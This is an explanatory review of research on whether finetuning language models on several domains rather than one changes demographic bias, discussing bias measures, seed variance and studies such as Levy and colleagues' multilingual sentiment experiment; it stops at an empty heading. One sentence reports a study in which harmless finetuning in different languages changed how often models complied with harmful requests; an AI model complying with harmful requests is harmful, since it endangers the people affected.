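# Does finetuning a language model on several domains change demographic bias compared with finetuning on one?

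## What is compared and how group bias is measured

A language model has demographic bias if its output depends systematically on the group that a text mentions or involves, such as a race, religion, nationality or gender. For example, a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative, shows this bias if it scores "The main character was a Jewish woman" differently when "Hindu" replaces "Jewish". One possible source of this bias is the text the model was trained on last.

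Most language models go through at least two stages of training. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and associations between groups and words. In finetuning, developers train the network further on a smaller dataset to fit it to a task or style of use. That dataset can be very small. The finetuning datasets in *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (Aguirre and Dredze, 2023) ranged from 5,376 social media posts to 156,000 tweets.

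A domain is a source or kind of text with its own topics, style and label frequencies, such as product reviews or comments under politicians' Facebook posts. The comparison is between two copies of the same pretrained model, one finetuned on data from one domain (single-domain finetuning) and the other on pooled data from two or more (multi-domain finetuning). The multi-domain copy may treat groups more alike, because the quirks of any one source influence it less. It may also pick up the second source's quirks and favour different groups.

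### Domain, dataset, task and language

Studies often change the domain together with the dataset or the task. One domain can supply many datasets, and a task is what the model has to predict. Aguirre and Dredze used two tasks from the review site Trustpilot, predicting a review's sentiment and its topic, so a model trained on both was trained on two tasks in one domain. They also paired predicting the sentiment of tweets with predicting that of Trustpilot reviews, which is roughly one task in two domains.

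Language often varies along with domain and dataset, though it doesn't have to. Levy, John and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*, trained sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews for English, Spanish and Chinese, on Facebook comments for Hebrew, and on tweets and hotel reviews for Italian. Pooling the five languages also pooled domains and datasets, so a difference between the pooled model and the Hebrew-only model could come from language, domain or dataset.

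The effects of individual pretraining choices are even harder to separate. Zhou, Camacho-Collados and Bollegala (2023), in *A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance*, compared 39 pretrained models that differed simultaneously in size, training text, language and tokenization method, and used a statistical model to estimate how much each of 30 factors mattered. They acknowledged that training models that differ in only one factor would be ideal, but said pretraining costs too much to do this. Finetuning costs far less, so researchers can usually afford a controlled experiment to test the effect of adding a second domain.

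### What else changes when a domain joins the mixture

The most obvious change is the amount of data. If a researcher adds 5,000 tweets to 5,000 reviews, the model sees twice as many examples. It also takes twice as many update steps, unless the researcher makes fewer passes through the data. The length of training may itself affect bias. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tracked gender bias in the openly released Pythia models during pretraining and found that bias can emerge suddenly and does not necessarily follow ordinary performance measures. Stopping the 6.9-billion-parameter model early improved the paper's fairness measure by 92.5% and reduced accuracy on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, by 1.7%. Those figures do not apply to finetuning, which is much shorter, but they are a reason to control when training stops.

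Label balance usually changes too. In Aguirre and Dredze's data, 84.5% of the Trustpilot sentiment reviews are positive, while the tweets are split evenly between happy and sad. A classifier trained on mostly positive text may score everything as more positive, whatever the group. Levy and colleagues suspected this in their models, whose training data had 4,425 positive and 2,193 negative texts. When they balanced the labels, average scores moved closer to the neutral value of 0.5.

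The demographic mix differs between sources, even within one website. Men under 35 wrote 54% of the Trustpilot reviews in the topic set and 23% of those in the sentiment set. The way examples are labeled also differs. Labels come from the reviewer's own star rating for Trustpilot reviews, from an emoji for tweets, and from human annotators for HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. Adding a domain with new annotators also adds their ideas of what counts as abuse.

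In a fair control, both models start from the same pretrained checkpoint (a saved state of the network) and train in one language, with the same number of examples and steps. Both training sets have the same share of each label, ideally within each demographic group and not just overall, and the same labelling rule applies to all the text. The researcher chooses each model's final checkpoint by the same criterion and tests both models on the same sentences.

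If the total amount of training data is held fixed, a half-and-half mixture of reviews and tweets contains only half the original reviews. Finetuning another model on that half alone separates the effect of losing reviews from the effect of adding tweets. The comparison also needs a single-domain model for every domain in the mixture. For example, if groups' scores differ by 0.10 after finetuning on reviews, 0.04 after finetuning on tweets, and 0.07 after finetuning on both, mixing domains would appear to reduce bias in a study that trained only the reviews model for comparison, but to increase it in a study that trained only the tweets model.

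### Level, spread and direction

Researchers often test for bias with template sentences, in which they fill one slot with different group names so that only the group changes. Say a model's average positive-sentiment scores for groups A, B and C are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. The level is the average over groups, 0.50. The spread is how far the groups differ from one another, which the standard deviation expresses:

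$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2 + 0^2 + 0.10^2}{3}} \approx 0.08$$

The direction is the order, with A on top and C at the bottom. Finetuning can alter any of these without the others.

| Case | A | B | C | Level | Spread (standard deviation) | Largest log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Every score 0.20 lower | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
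| Order reversed | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Gaps halved | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Lowering every score by 0.20 makes the model gloomier about everyone and leaves the groups exactly as far apart as before. Reversing the order matters a great deal to members of A and C, yet the standard deviation does not move. It falls only when the gaps shrink. (The last column belongs to a ratio measure that comes up below.)

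A mixture of domains therefore *reduces* bias if it lowers the spread, and *shifts* bias if it changes which groups score higher while the spread stays roughly the same. If only the level of the scores changes, the mixture has neither reduced nor shifted bias.

Further training can shrink the gap between two groups while reversing which one the model favours. In *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma-2, an open model from Google, questions about wealth and compared the probabilities of a female and a male answer. At first the probabilities were 0.62 for the female answer and 0.38 for the male one. The researchers then applied "unlearning", further training meant to weaken the model's links between gender and money, and the probabilities became 0.425 and 0.575. The gap shrank from 0.24 to 0.15, but the male answer was now more likely. Reporting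 only the size of the gap would show the improvement but not the reversal.

### Measures on template sentences

Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, collected 26 measures of group bias from the literature on language processing and showed that 22 of them are variants of three general ones. Levy and colleagues took two measures from this framework for their sentiment experiment. The Multi-group Comparison Metric, or MCM, measures spread:

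$$\mathrm{MCM} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S_j \in S} \mathrm{std}\big(p(S_j^{t_1}),\, p(S_j^{t_2}),\, \dots,\, p(S_j^{t_m})\big)$$

Here *S* is the set of templates, *t*₁ to *t*ₘ are the groups, and *p* is the probability of positive sentiment that the model assigns to template *j* with a given group in the slot. The MCM is the standard deviation of *p* across groups for each template, averaged over templates. A model whose scores never depend on the group has an MCM of zero.

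MCM has no sign, so it doesn't show the direction of a bias. It also dilutes harm to a single group, a problem that Czarnowska and colleagues describe for aggregate measures in general. If one group scores 0.20 below the rest, the standard deviation is about 0.075 across six religions but about 0.047 across seventeen nationalities. Levy and colleagues tested these numbers of groups, so their MCMs for religion and nationality are not directly comparable. Comparing the same attribute before and after a change of training data avoids this problem.

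The Vector-valued Background Comparison Metric, or VBCM, restores the direction. It gives one number per group:

$$\mathrm{VBCM}(t_i) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S_j \in S} \Big[p(S_j^{t_i}) - p(B^{t_i,S_j})\Big]$$

The background term *B* is the average over all groups on the same template. In the example above, VBCM is +0.10 for A, zero for B and −0.10 for C. Subtracting 0.20 from every score doesn't change these values, and reversing the order flips their signs.

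Averaging over templates can hide bias here too. Suppose group A scores 0.7 and group B 0.3 on one template, and the scores swap on another. VBCM is then zero for both groups, while MCM is 0.20. Researchers need both measures, and preferably the scores on individual templates, to distinguish a reduction in bias from a shift.

Every template measure is limited by the sentences it uses. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a widely used template set, cannot reveal stereotyped associations outside the templates' vocabulary. Templates also test only the groups named in their sentences. They can't show whether a classifier makes more mistakes on text *written by* older women, for example, which requires real texts with known authors and correct labels.

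### Measures on labelled text

Differential equalized odds, written ε-DEO, compares error patterns across groups. For every pair of groups *g*ᵢ and *g*ⱼ, every true label *y* and every predicted label *ŷ*, a model *M* must satisfy

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \;\le\; \frac{\Pr(M(x)=\hat{y} \mid g_i,\, y)}{\Pr(M(x)=\hat{y} \mid g_j,\, y)} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}$$

and the model's score is the smallest ε that works. In other words, ε is the largest gap between two groups' prediction rates, on a logarithmic scale, among texts that have the same correct label. Zero means equal rates everywhere.

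This measure is derived from differential fairness, which Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, modelled on the 80% rule, a guideline in US employment law. The rule says that a disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes should be at least 0.8 times the advantaged group's, which corresponds to an ε of 0.22. Foulds and colleagues wanted small minorities to count in full, and criticised an earlier measure that weights each group's disadvantage by its share of the population. In their toy example, a majority gets the good outcome with probability 0.8 and a minority with probability 0.1. The ratio is 8 and ε is 2.08, however small the minority. The weighted measure falls from 0.175 when the minority is half the population to 0.03 when it is a twentieth.

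Differential fairness does not take the correct label into account. Aguirre and Dredze introduced a version that conditions on the label, because labels can legitimately depend on the group. For example, breast cancer is much more common in women, and a good diagnostic model would account for this. Aguirre and Dredze also built a training penalty from this revised measure.

Because ε-DEO is based on ratios, a small difference between two low rates can produce a large ε. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 99% of truly positive texts for one group and 97% for another. The error rates are 1% and 3%, so the ratio is 3 and ε is 1.10. Another classifier gets 60% and 50% right. Its largest ratio is 1.25 and its ε is 0.22, so it scores as about five times fairer even though it is nearly useless to both groups. Czarnowska and colleagues warn that ratio measures amplify differences in this way when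 the underlying scores are low. This amplification also explains the last column of the table above. If the three scores are rates of positive prediction for texts with one true label, a drop in their overall level alone raises ε from 0.41 to 0.69.

A model can have a low ε and still classify poorly. Aguirre and Dredze trained a hate speech classifier with the fairness penalty and got an F1 score (a summary of how well a classifier finds each class) of 71.5 and an ε of 1.63. When they froze the pretrained part of the network, so that only the final layer could learn, ε dropped to 0.69 and F1 to 61.8. They attribute the lower ε to the frozen models doing equally badly for all groups.

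Small groups also make bias estimates noisy. Of the 681 posts in the HateXplain test set, roughly 35 are about Hispanic people, and around 20% of all posts are non-toxic. If that proportion holds within the group, its error rate on non-toxic posts is based on about seven examples, and a single post changes the rate by 14 percentage points. The maximum over all groups and labels can therefore depend on that one post.

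Worst-group accuracy is simpler. It is the accuracy on whichever subgroup the model handles worst:

$$\min_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

where *n*ᵍ is the number of test examples in subgroup *g*. A model cannot do well on this measure by failing everyone equally, which is its advantage over ε-DEO. It ignores every other group, however. If the worst group stays at 70% while the others climb from 75% to 95%, worst-group accuracy does not change and the spread has grown a good deal. It can also stay the same while a different group becomes the worst one, and that is a shift in direction.

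### Measures on generated text

Chatbots and other text generators do not output a label, so researchers sample text and score it afterwards. A common measure is the rate of toxic output per group. One gives the model many prompts that mention group *g*, runs a toxicity classifier over the *n*ᵍ continuations, and counts those above a threshold τ:

$$R_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n_g} \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{tox}(\text{output}_i) \ge \tau]$$

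The level of toxicity and its spread across groups are easy to confuse. Suppose finetuning cuts the toxic rates for three groups from 10%, 6% and 2% to 5%, 3% and 1%. The differences have halved, but the first group still gets toxic text five times as often as the third. Whether bias has fallen depends on whether it is measured by differences or ratios, so it is best to report the rates themselves. By the definition above, which uses absolute differences, spread has fallen, mostly because the model became less toxic overall.

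The rate depends on the threshold, and it misses polite stereotypes. It also counts refusals as harmless, even if the model refuses more often for one group than for another. The scoring tool can add bias too. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* tests for this by running scoring tools on sentence pairs that differ only in the group, so any gap in scores must come from the tool. A gender-polarity scorer showed the strongest bias and a sentiment scorer a moderate one, while the toxicity classifier Perspective showed none. This result supports using Perspective on simple template sentences, but it is weaker evidence about the longer, messier text that a chatbot produces.

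### Random seeds

Two finetuning runs on identical data do not produce identical models. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, affects the result mainly through the order of the training batches and the starting values of newly added parameters. The paper adds that comparisons across several seeds are rare because finetuning large models is expensive.

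The clearest evidence of how much the random seed affects group gaps comes from speech recognition. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) adapted a speech model to 460 hours of read English, varying the seed and how strongly the system compresses the audio. It measured the gap between ethnic groups' word error rates, divided by the overall error rate. In a balanced grid of three seeds and three compression settings, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in that gap and compression for 8.3%. For gender and age, however, compression accounted for about 90% of the variation.

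Ordinary validation would not have caught this variation between seeds. Across six seeds, error varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings similar to the training data, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more diverse collection. Template sentences also differ from the reviews or tweets a classifier was trained on, so two runs with the same validation accuracy may well differ on the templates. Ginjala and colleagues calculate that the ethnicity gaps of two single runs must differ by more than 0.30 before the difference exceeds seed variation. With three runs on each side, the same calculation gives about 0.17. Both thresholds depend on a spread estimated from only six runs.

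When they moved to 960 hours of more varied recordings, the seed had a larger effect than compression in 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23, but they could not tell whether this was due to the amount of data or its variety. Accuracy on text tasks gives some reason to suspect the amount. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports variances over five seeds that correspond to a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points on a textual-entailment task and 0.3 on a question-matching task, and suggests dataset size as one likely cause of the difference. So a multi-domain model may vary less from run to run than a single-domain one without being any fairer on average.

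The effect of the finetuning data can be much larger than the variation between random seeds. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) finetuned a Llama model on two very different datasets, three times each, and measured how far its internal representations of 24 social groups moved towards bias. The averages for the two datasets differed by 0.38, while the standard deviations across seeds were 0.013 and 0.024, so the choice of seed would not hide the difference. Differences between finetuning on a single domain and on a mixture are often much smaller, and measuring them requires at least several seeds per condition.

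### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

The same model can look less biased on one measure and more biased on another. Arzaghi and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1 to judge credit risk on the German Credit dataset, with and without first making the model unlearn gender stereotypes. Unlearning cut the difference in accuracy between men and women from 0.146 to 0.084. But it raised the difference in the rate of favourable predictions from 0.050 to 0.118, and the equalized-odds gap, which compares error rates, from 0.130 to 0.240. The dataset is small and the figures are noisy, but reporting only one of the three measures would have suggested either a clear improvement or a clear worsening, depending on which was chosen.

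Joint training can also reduce bias on one measure while increasing it on another. In an appendix table in Aguirre and Dredze, training on both Trustpilot tasks instead of one lowered ε-DEO for sentiment from 0.83 to 0.66 but widened the F1 gap between groups from 3.8 to 4.8 points. The main results give different figures for the same comparison. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites an analysis in which one model's fairness scores varied so much with design and evaluation choices that someone could "hack" the measure by picking a convenient score. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the measure before they see the results.

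An average bias score can also fall because opposing preferences cancel out, even if the individual preferences are just as strong. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested ten open models on stereotype items in English and seven other languages. Each item offers a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation, and a score of 0.5 means no preference. The average was lower than in English for all 70 pairs of model and language, but in six of the seven languages individual scores were about as far from 0.5 as in English. In those languages the stereotypes had not clearly weakened, and more of the preferences cancelled out in the average. The pattern of scores across items also changed with translation. An item's English score correlated at only 0.23 with its score in translation, compared with 0.48 when Kumar reworded the item in English.

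Kumar's rewordings also show roughly how much of a difference is noise. Rewording alone moved a model's average over about 360 items by about 0.008. Levy and colleagues had 27 templates for race. If scores on those templates are as sensitive to wording as scores on Kumar's items, rewording would move their average by about 0.03 without any change to the model.

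## Sentiment models finetuned on one or several review and social media domains

The most direct comparison of one domain with several comes from an experiment about languages. Levy and colleagues tested whether a sentiment classifier treats groups more alike when it is trained on five languages together instead of one. They had no sentiment data from a single domain in all five languages, so their multilingual training data also mixed domains. Because the domains might matter, they added a smaller experiment using only Amazon reviews.

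### Models, data and test sentences

Levy and colleagues used multilingual BERT (mBERT), a model with 110 million parameters that Google pretrained on Wikipedia text in about a hundred languages. It dates from 2018 and is tiny by present standards. They finetuned separate copies of the model for sentiment on English, Spanish, Chinese, Italian and Hebrew, and another copy on all five together. They ran each version with three random seeds and averaged the results. Each finetuned copy returns a probability that a text is positive.

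The sources differed in how they were labelled as well as in domain. For the Amazon reviews in English, Spanish and Chinese, one or two stars counted as negative and four or five as positive. Human annotators labelled the Hebrew comments, which came from politicians' Facebook pages. An Italian hotel review counted as positive if it was positive about more than half of the aspects it covered, such as cleanliness and price. The Italian data also included tweets, so even the Italian-only model was finetuned on more than one domain.

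The researchers cut the datasets to the same size, apparently 6,618 training texts per language, two thirds of them positive, so pooling did not combine sources with different label frequencies. The pooled set of five languages had about 33,000 texts. Since every model could make up to ten passes through its data, the pooled model could also take about five times as many update steps as a model trained on one language.

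The test sentences came from Czarnowska and colleagues' English templates, such as "Everyone hates Jewish women" and "This summit is a wonderful event to celebrate Hispanic men". Levy and colleagues had human translators put them into the other four languages and other native speakers check the translations. The sentences covered five racial groups, six religious groups (counting atheism), 17 nationalities and two genders. Spanish, Italian and Hebrew grammar requires a choice of gender, so nearly every template names a woman or a man, and the paper gives separate results for each. The templates that varied only gender yielded just 54 sentences, on which the five-language models showed no significant difference between women and men. The MCM table excludes these sentences.

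### The spread between groups

In each cell below, the first number is the MCM (the average standard deviation across groups) after finetuning on that language alone, and the second is the MCM after finetuning on all five.

| Language | Race, women | Race, men | Religion, women | Religion, men | Nationality, women | Nationality, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.045 → 0.036 | 0.058 → 0.048 | 0.059 → 0.078 | 0.063 → 0.096 | 0.030 → 0.052 | 0.043 → 0.054 |
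| Spanish | 0.078 → 0.127 | 0.062 → 0.069 | 0.053 → 0.058 | 0.056 → 0.070 | 0.070 → 0.121 | 0.081 → 0.123 |
| Chinese | 0.089 → 0.107 | 0.084 → 0.098 | 0.052 → 0.104 | 0.056 → 0.101 | 0.041 → 0.089 | 0.042 → 0.082 |
| Italian | 0.110 → 0.077 | 0.075 → 0.069 | 0.092 → 0.100 | 0.087 → 0.099 | 0.054 → 0.122 | 0.070 → 0.087 |
| Hebrew | 0.096 → 0.135 | 0.104 → 0.162 | 0.161 → 0.246 | 0.167 → 0.217 | 0.078 → 0.202 | 0.087 → 0.154 |

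The spread rose in 26 of the 30 comparisons. The exceptions were race in English and Italian, for both women and men. On Chinese sentences about women, the spread across religions doubled from 0.052 to 0.104. In Hebrew, the spread across nationalities rose from 0.078 to 0.202, while in Spanish the spread across religions rose only slightly, from 0.053 to 0.058. Averaged over all 30 comparisons, the MCM rose about 40%, from 0.075 to 0.106. Nationality accounts for much of this increase, with an average rise of 82%, compared with 16% for race. Levy and colleagues conclude that multilingual finetuning amplifies bias in most cases.

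The thirty cells behind the 26-out-of-30 count are not independent trials, because the second number in each cell comes from the same three pooled models. If those three models happened to react strongly to group names, nearly every cell would rise. The paper does not report the variation between seeds, so we cannot tell how likely that is.

Another table in the same paper adds to the doubt. It gives MCMs for mBERT finetuned on all five languages, also averaged over three runs, and Levy and colleagues write that they reused this model for the comparison with single languages. Yet all 30 values are lower than the pooled values above, for example 0.035 instead of 0.127 for race in Spanish sentences about women. With these lower values, the spread is larger after pooled finetuning than after single-language finetuning in 14 comparisons, smaller in 15 and the same in one. The pooled average is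 then 0.076, almost the same as the single-language average of 0.075.

The paper does not explain the discrepancy. If the second table comes from new finetuning runs, variation between runs is about as large as the reported effect. A less worrying explanation is that the two tables average in a different order. The standard deviation of the three models' averaged probabilities is always lower than or equal to the average of their separate standard deviations. In that case, the single-language values would also shrink if calculated the same way, and the comparison in the table above would still be fair.

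Bias also depends heavily on the pretrained model. Levy and colleagues finetuned a second multilingual model, XLM-R, on the same five-language data. On English sentences about women, XLM-R had a smaller spread than mBERT across religions (0.010 against 0.071) but a larger one across races (0.090 against 0.027). They compared one language with five only for mBERT, so the rise with five languages could be specific to that model.

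The Hebrew figures, which have the widest spreads in the table, need particular caution. On a separate test of 187 film subtitles, the five-language mBERT models classified 78.7% correctly in English and 63.4% in Hebrew, where they did only slightly better than the 57.8% they would have scored by always answering "negative". The predictions of such a weak classifier may change erratically with any change of wording, including a change of group name.

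The reported numbers don't show whether pooling the languages changed which groups scored higher, because Levy and colleagues give VBCMs, each group's distance from the average, only for models finetuned on all five languages. For the single-language models they give only bar charts of group averages, so the experiment is much stronger evidence about how far apart the groups scored than about which groups were favoured. The pooled mBERT models scored Black people below the average for all races in every language, by 0.002 to 0.098. They also favoured nationalities associated with the language of the sentence. For example, Israelis scored 0.115 above average in Hebrew sentences about women.

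### The level of the scores and the balance of labels

Pooling languages also made scores more negative than single-language finetuning did in every language except Hebrew, where scores became more positive. The positive lean that Levy and colleagues reduced by balancing the labels appeared mainly in the Chinese-only and Hebrew-only models and in the pooled model's Hebrew scores.

Label imbalance explains this lean better than it explains the effect of pooling. The single-language sets and the pooled set were all two thirds positive, so the share of positive labels can't explain why the pooled model's scores differed. The paper shows the balanced models only in bar charts, without MCMs, so we don't know whether the spread would still rise in 26 of 30 comparisons after balancing.

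The level also bears on the spread, because of how a classifier produces a probability. The network computes an internal score *z* and converts it with a curve that flattens towards both ends:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose that swapping one group name for another always moves *z* by 0.5. The swap then changes *p* by about 0.045 when *p* is near 0.9 and by about 0.124 when *p* is near 0.5. If a model only became less confident that texts are positive, and its scores fell from about 0.9 to about 0.5, the spread between groups would nearly triple even though the group name's effect on *z* stayed the same. This may have contributed to the Chinese results, where scores began high and then fell. The size of the contribution depends on the scores of individual templates, which the paper does not report.

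### Amazon reviews alone

For the domain experiment, Levy and colleagues kept English, Spanish and Chinese, the three languages for which they had Amazon reviews, and finetuned a pooled model on those reviews only. They plotted each group's average score for the single-language and pooled models next to the same plot for the original mixture. They report in one sentence that multilingual finetuning on a single domain "diminishes the differences in probabilities".

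This could mean that the scores for Buddhists, Christians, Jews and the other groups moved closer to one another, or that the pooled model's scores moved closer to those of the single-language model. Either can happen without the other. Suppose an English-only model gives two groups 0.60 and 0.50, a model trained on the five-language mixture gives them 0.45 and 0.35, and a model trained on Amazon reviews in three languages gives them 0.58 and 0.48. The difference between the pooled and English-only models shrinks from 0.15 to 0.02, but the groups are still 0.10 apart.

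The context suggests that the sentence refers to a difference between models. The sentence directly follows a passage on how multilingual finetuning raises or lowers scores compared with single-language finetuning, and Levy and colleagues present the experiment as a test of what *multilingual* finetuning does within one domain. The English-only, Spanish-only and Chinese-only models were trained on Amazon reviews in both plots, so only the pooled model's training data differs between the plots. On this reading, the experiment concerns the level of the scores and does not settle whether their spread changes.

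The other reading has some support. In their limitations section, the researchers warn that using different domains might make bias worse in some languages, because people discuss different subjects in each domain. Worse bias would mean a wider spread between groups. But they offer this only as a possibility, and they claim no finding about domains in the abstract or conclusion.

The ambiguity remains in the published version of December 2023. In the preprint of May 2023, Levy and colleagues introduced the plots as results of "finetuning on several versus one domain". The published version omits that phrase but leaves the sentence about differences unchanged. Both versions present the result only as bar charts of averages over templates, which are not enough to calculate an MCM, and neither reports a significance test.

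### What dropping the other domains also removed

Even with a full table of MCMs, the domain experiment could not isolate the effect of domain. Removing the Facebook comments, tweets and hotel reviews also removed Hebrew, Italian and, if the amount per language stayed the same, two fifths of the data. The share of English reviews in the pool rose from a fifth to a third. A pooled model trained on a larger share of English reviews should resemble the English-only model more closely, whatever else the pool contains.

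The table lists the finetuning sets that a full comparison would need for English, with approximate sizes.

| Finetuning data | Languages | Domains | Texts | Tested by Levy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Amazon reviews | 1 | 1 | 6,600 | Yes |
| English, Spanish and Chinese Amazon reviews | 3 | 1 | 19,900 | Yes, in plots only |
| The full five-language mixture | 5 | 4 | 33,100 | Yes |
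| English Amazon reviews mixed with English tweets, hotel reviews and Facebook comments | 1 | 4 | 6,600 | No |
| English tweets, hotel reviews or Facebook comments alone | 1 | 1 | 6,600 | No |
| English, Spanish and Chinese texts from all four domains | 3 | 4 | 19,900 | No |
| Amazon reviews in all five languages | 5 | 1 | 33,100 | No |

The most important missing experiment is finetuning a model on a mixture of English texts from all four domains. Comparing it with models finetuned on equally large English sets from each domain alone would answer the question while keeping language and amount of data constant. A model finetuned on English, Spanish and Chinese texts from all four domains would be almost as useful, because the existing Amazon-only model uses the same three languages. Levy and colleagues could not finetune on Amazon reviews in all five languages because the review collection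 they used has no Hebrew or Italian.

The wider spread in Hebrew must have come from something other than the political comments, such as the new languages, the longer training or chance. Political comments made up all of the Hebrew-only training data and only a fifth of the pool, yet the spread was wider with the pool in all six Hebrew comparisons. They could still have widened the spread in other languages, since people arguing under a politician's post are more likely to disparage a religion or nationality than people reviewing a product.

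### Changing the language while keeping the domain

Nobody appears to have repeated the domain comparison. Few experiments change only the language, and the survey *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) lists the scarcity of multilingual mitigation experiments among the field's gaps. There is still enough evidence to ask whether language alone could have produced a rise like the one in Levy and colleagues' table.

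In the closest study, *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023) finetuned all their models on Amazon reviews to predict a rating from 1 to 5. They then tested the models on pairs of sentences that differed only in gender or in race or immigrant background. For German, for example, they compared a German-only BERT finetuned on German reviews, mBERT finetuned on the same reviews, and mBERT finetuned on English reviews. The first two models differ in pretraining, while the two mBERT models differ in the language of their finetuning data and also in its size, since the English set was about ten times as large.

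In five of nine tests, mBERT finetuned on English reviews was more biased than the model that had seen only the target language, and in the other four it was about equally biased. Gender bias increased in Japanese, English and Chinese, and racial or anti-immigrant bias increased in German and Spanish. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues attribute most of the increase to multilingual pretraining, but the English reviews caused the increases in gender bias in Chinese and racial bias in Spanish. But English reviews also weakened mBERT's tendency, after finetuning on German reviews, to give sentences about minorities the lowest possible rating.

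Changing the finetuning language can therefore alter group bias while the domain stays the same, so Levy and colleagues' result could have arisen without any effect of domain. This evidence is only indirect, though, because these models learned from one language instead of another, whereas pooling combines languages. The study also confirms that bias depends on the random seed. Bias varied substantially between runs even when accuracy on reviews was stable, so the researchers trained every model five times and took a majority vote. They note that they also lacked suitable data to isolate the effect of domain.

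Pooling languages while holding the total amount of text constant has so far been tried in pretraining. In *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?*, Nie, Fromm and colleagues (2024) trained five single-language models and one multilingual model from scratch, each on about 52 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The multilingual model was less biased in all five languages on two stereotype benchmarks. However, it scored only 27% to 30% on a multiple-choice reading comprehension test, compared with 32% to 35% for the single-language models and 25% for guessing. On one of the bias benchmarks, it did better when the right answer was that the text didn't say, and worse when the text did contain the answer, so some of its apparent fairness may come from a greater tendency to answer "I don't know".

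Levy and colleagues found that multilingual pretraining had no consistent effect on bias, although Nie and colleagues cite them as evidence that it usually lowers bias. In the pretraining experiment that Levy and colleagues ran alongside their finetuning one, the MCM rose in 14 of 30 comparisons, fell in 15 and did not change in one. Neither study suggests that exposure to several languages inherently widens the spread, so features specific to the finetuning mixture, including its domains and extra training steps, are more plausible causes. However, the two studies used different measures. Levy and colleagues measured sentiment scores, while Nie and colleagues measured a preference for stereotyped sentences and answers.

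In newer chat models, the content of finetuning text in one language can affect bias in others. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, finetuned models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 in English only and measured bias in other languages. Finetuning on about 95,000 English sentences designed to counter demographic bias reduced it on three benchmarks in nearly all cases, but also made the models worse at replying in the language of the prompt. The same training method with about 1,100 preferred answers from another debiasing dataset did not reliably reduce bias. Since English text can change how a model treats groups in Dutch or Spanish, English reviews in a pooled training set could affect a sentiment model's scores for Hebrew sentences.

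Finetuning on translations of the same examples can remove almost all differences in content between languages. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, finetuned six small models on the same 1,000 harmless examples in nine languages and found that the choice of language alone changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. They did not measure group bias, but their design would suit it well. Translating one set of Amazon reviews and one set of political comments into all five languages would separate the effects of language and domain.

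The effect of pooling also depends on which languages are included. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) trained Gemma-4 models to detect hate speech using data from either one language or 14 together. Pooling improved performance in seven languages and reduced it in the other seven, by as much as 12 points in Persian and Malay. When the pool contained only languages that had helped one another in earlier tests, performance did not fall in any language. These scores measure hate speech detection, which can improve while bias gets worse. Still, they are a reason not to treat Levy and colleagues' five-language mixture as typical, because a pool that omitted or replaced Hebrew might have produced different results.

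## Abuse detection with domain and gender varied separately

In the sentiment experiments, language and dataset changed along with the domain. In *DODO Learning*, Kirk, Williams and colleagues (2023) kept the language and platform fixed by finetuning models to detect abuse in English tweets sent to British public figures. Their dataset, DoDo (for domain and demographic), covers two domains (football and politics) and two target groups (women and men). Each combination has its own training and test set, so the domain can change while the gender stays the same, and vice versa.

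### The four cells

The four combinations, or cells, are tweets to male footballers, female footballers, male members of parliament (MPs) and female MPs. Each cell has 3,000 tweets for training, 1,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing. Annotators labelled every tweet as abusive, critical, neutral or positive. Attacks on an MP's decisions count as critical, while threats, slurs, insults and mockery count as abusive.

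The test tweets are a random sample, so abuse is as rare in them as it was on Twitter. Of the 3,000 test tweets to female footballers, 43 are abusive, compared with 103 for male footballers, 373 for female MPs and 392 for male MPs. The researchers picked half the training tweets at random and half because they contained a word from a list of abusive terms. Even so, abuse makes up only 16% of the training tweets to female footballers, compared with 29% to 34% in the other three groups.

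The experiment isolates gender better than it isolates domain. Several thousand crowdworkers, mostly from Venezuela and the United States, labelled the football tweets, while 23 selected annotators, mostly British, labelled the political ones. The political annotators agreed with one another more often. Tweets to MPs are also longer and mostly critical or abusive, while most tweets to footballers are positive. Any effect of domain in this study therefore includes the effects of differences in labelling and label frequencies.

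### Fixed and full budgets

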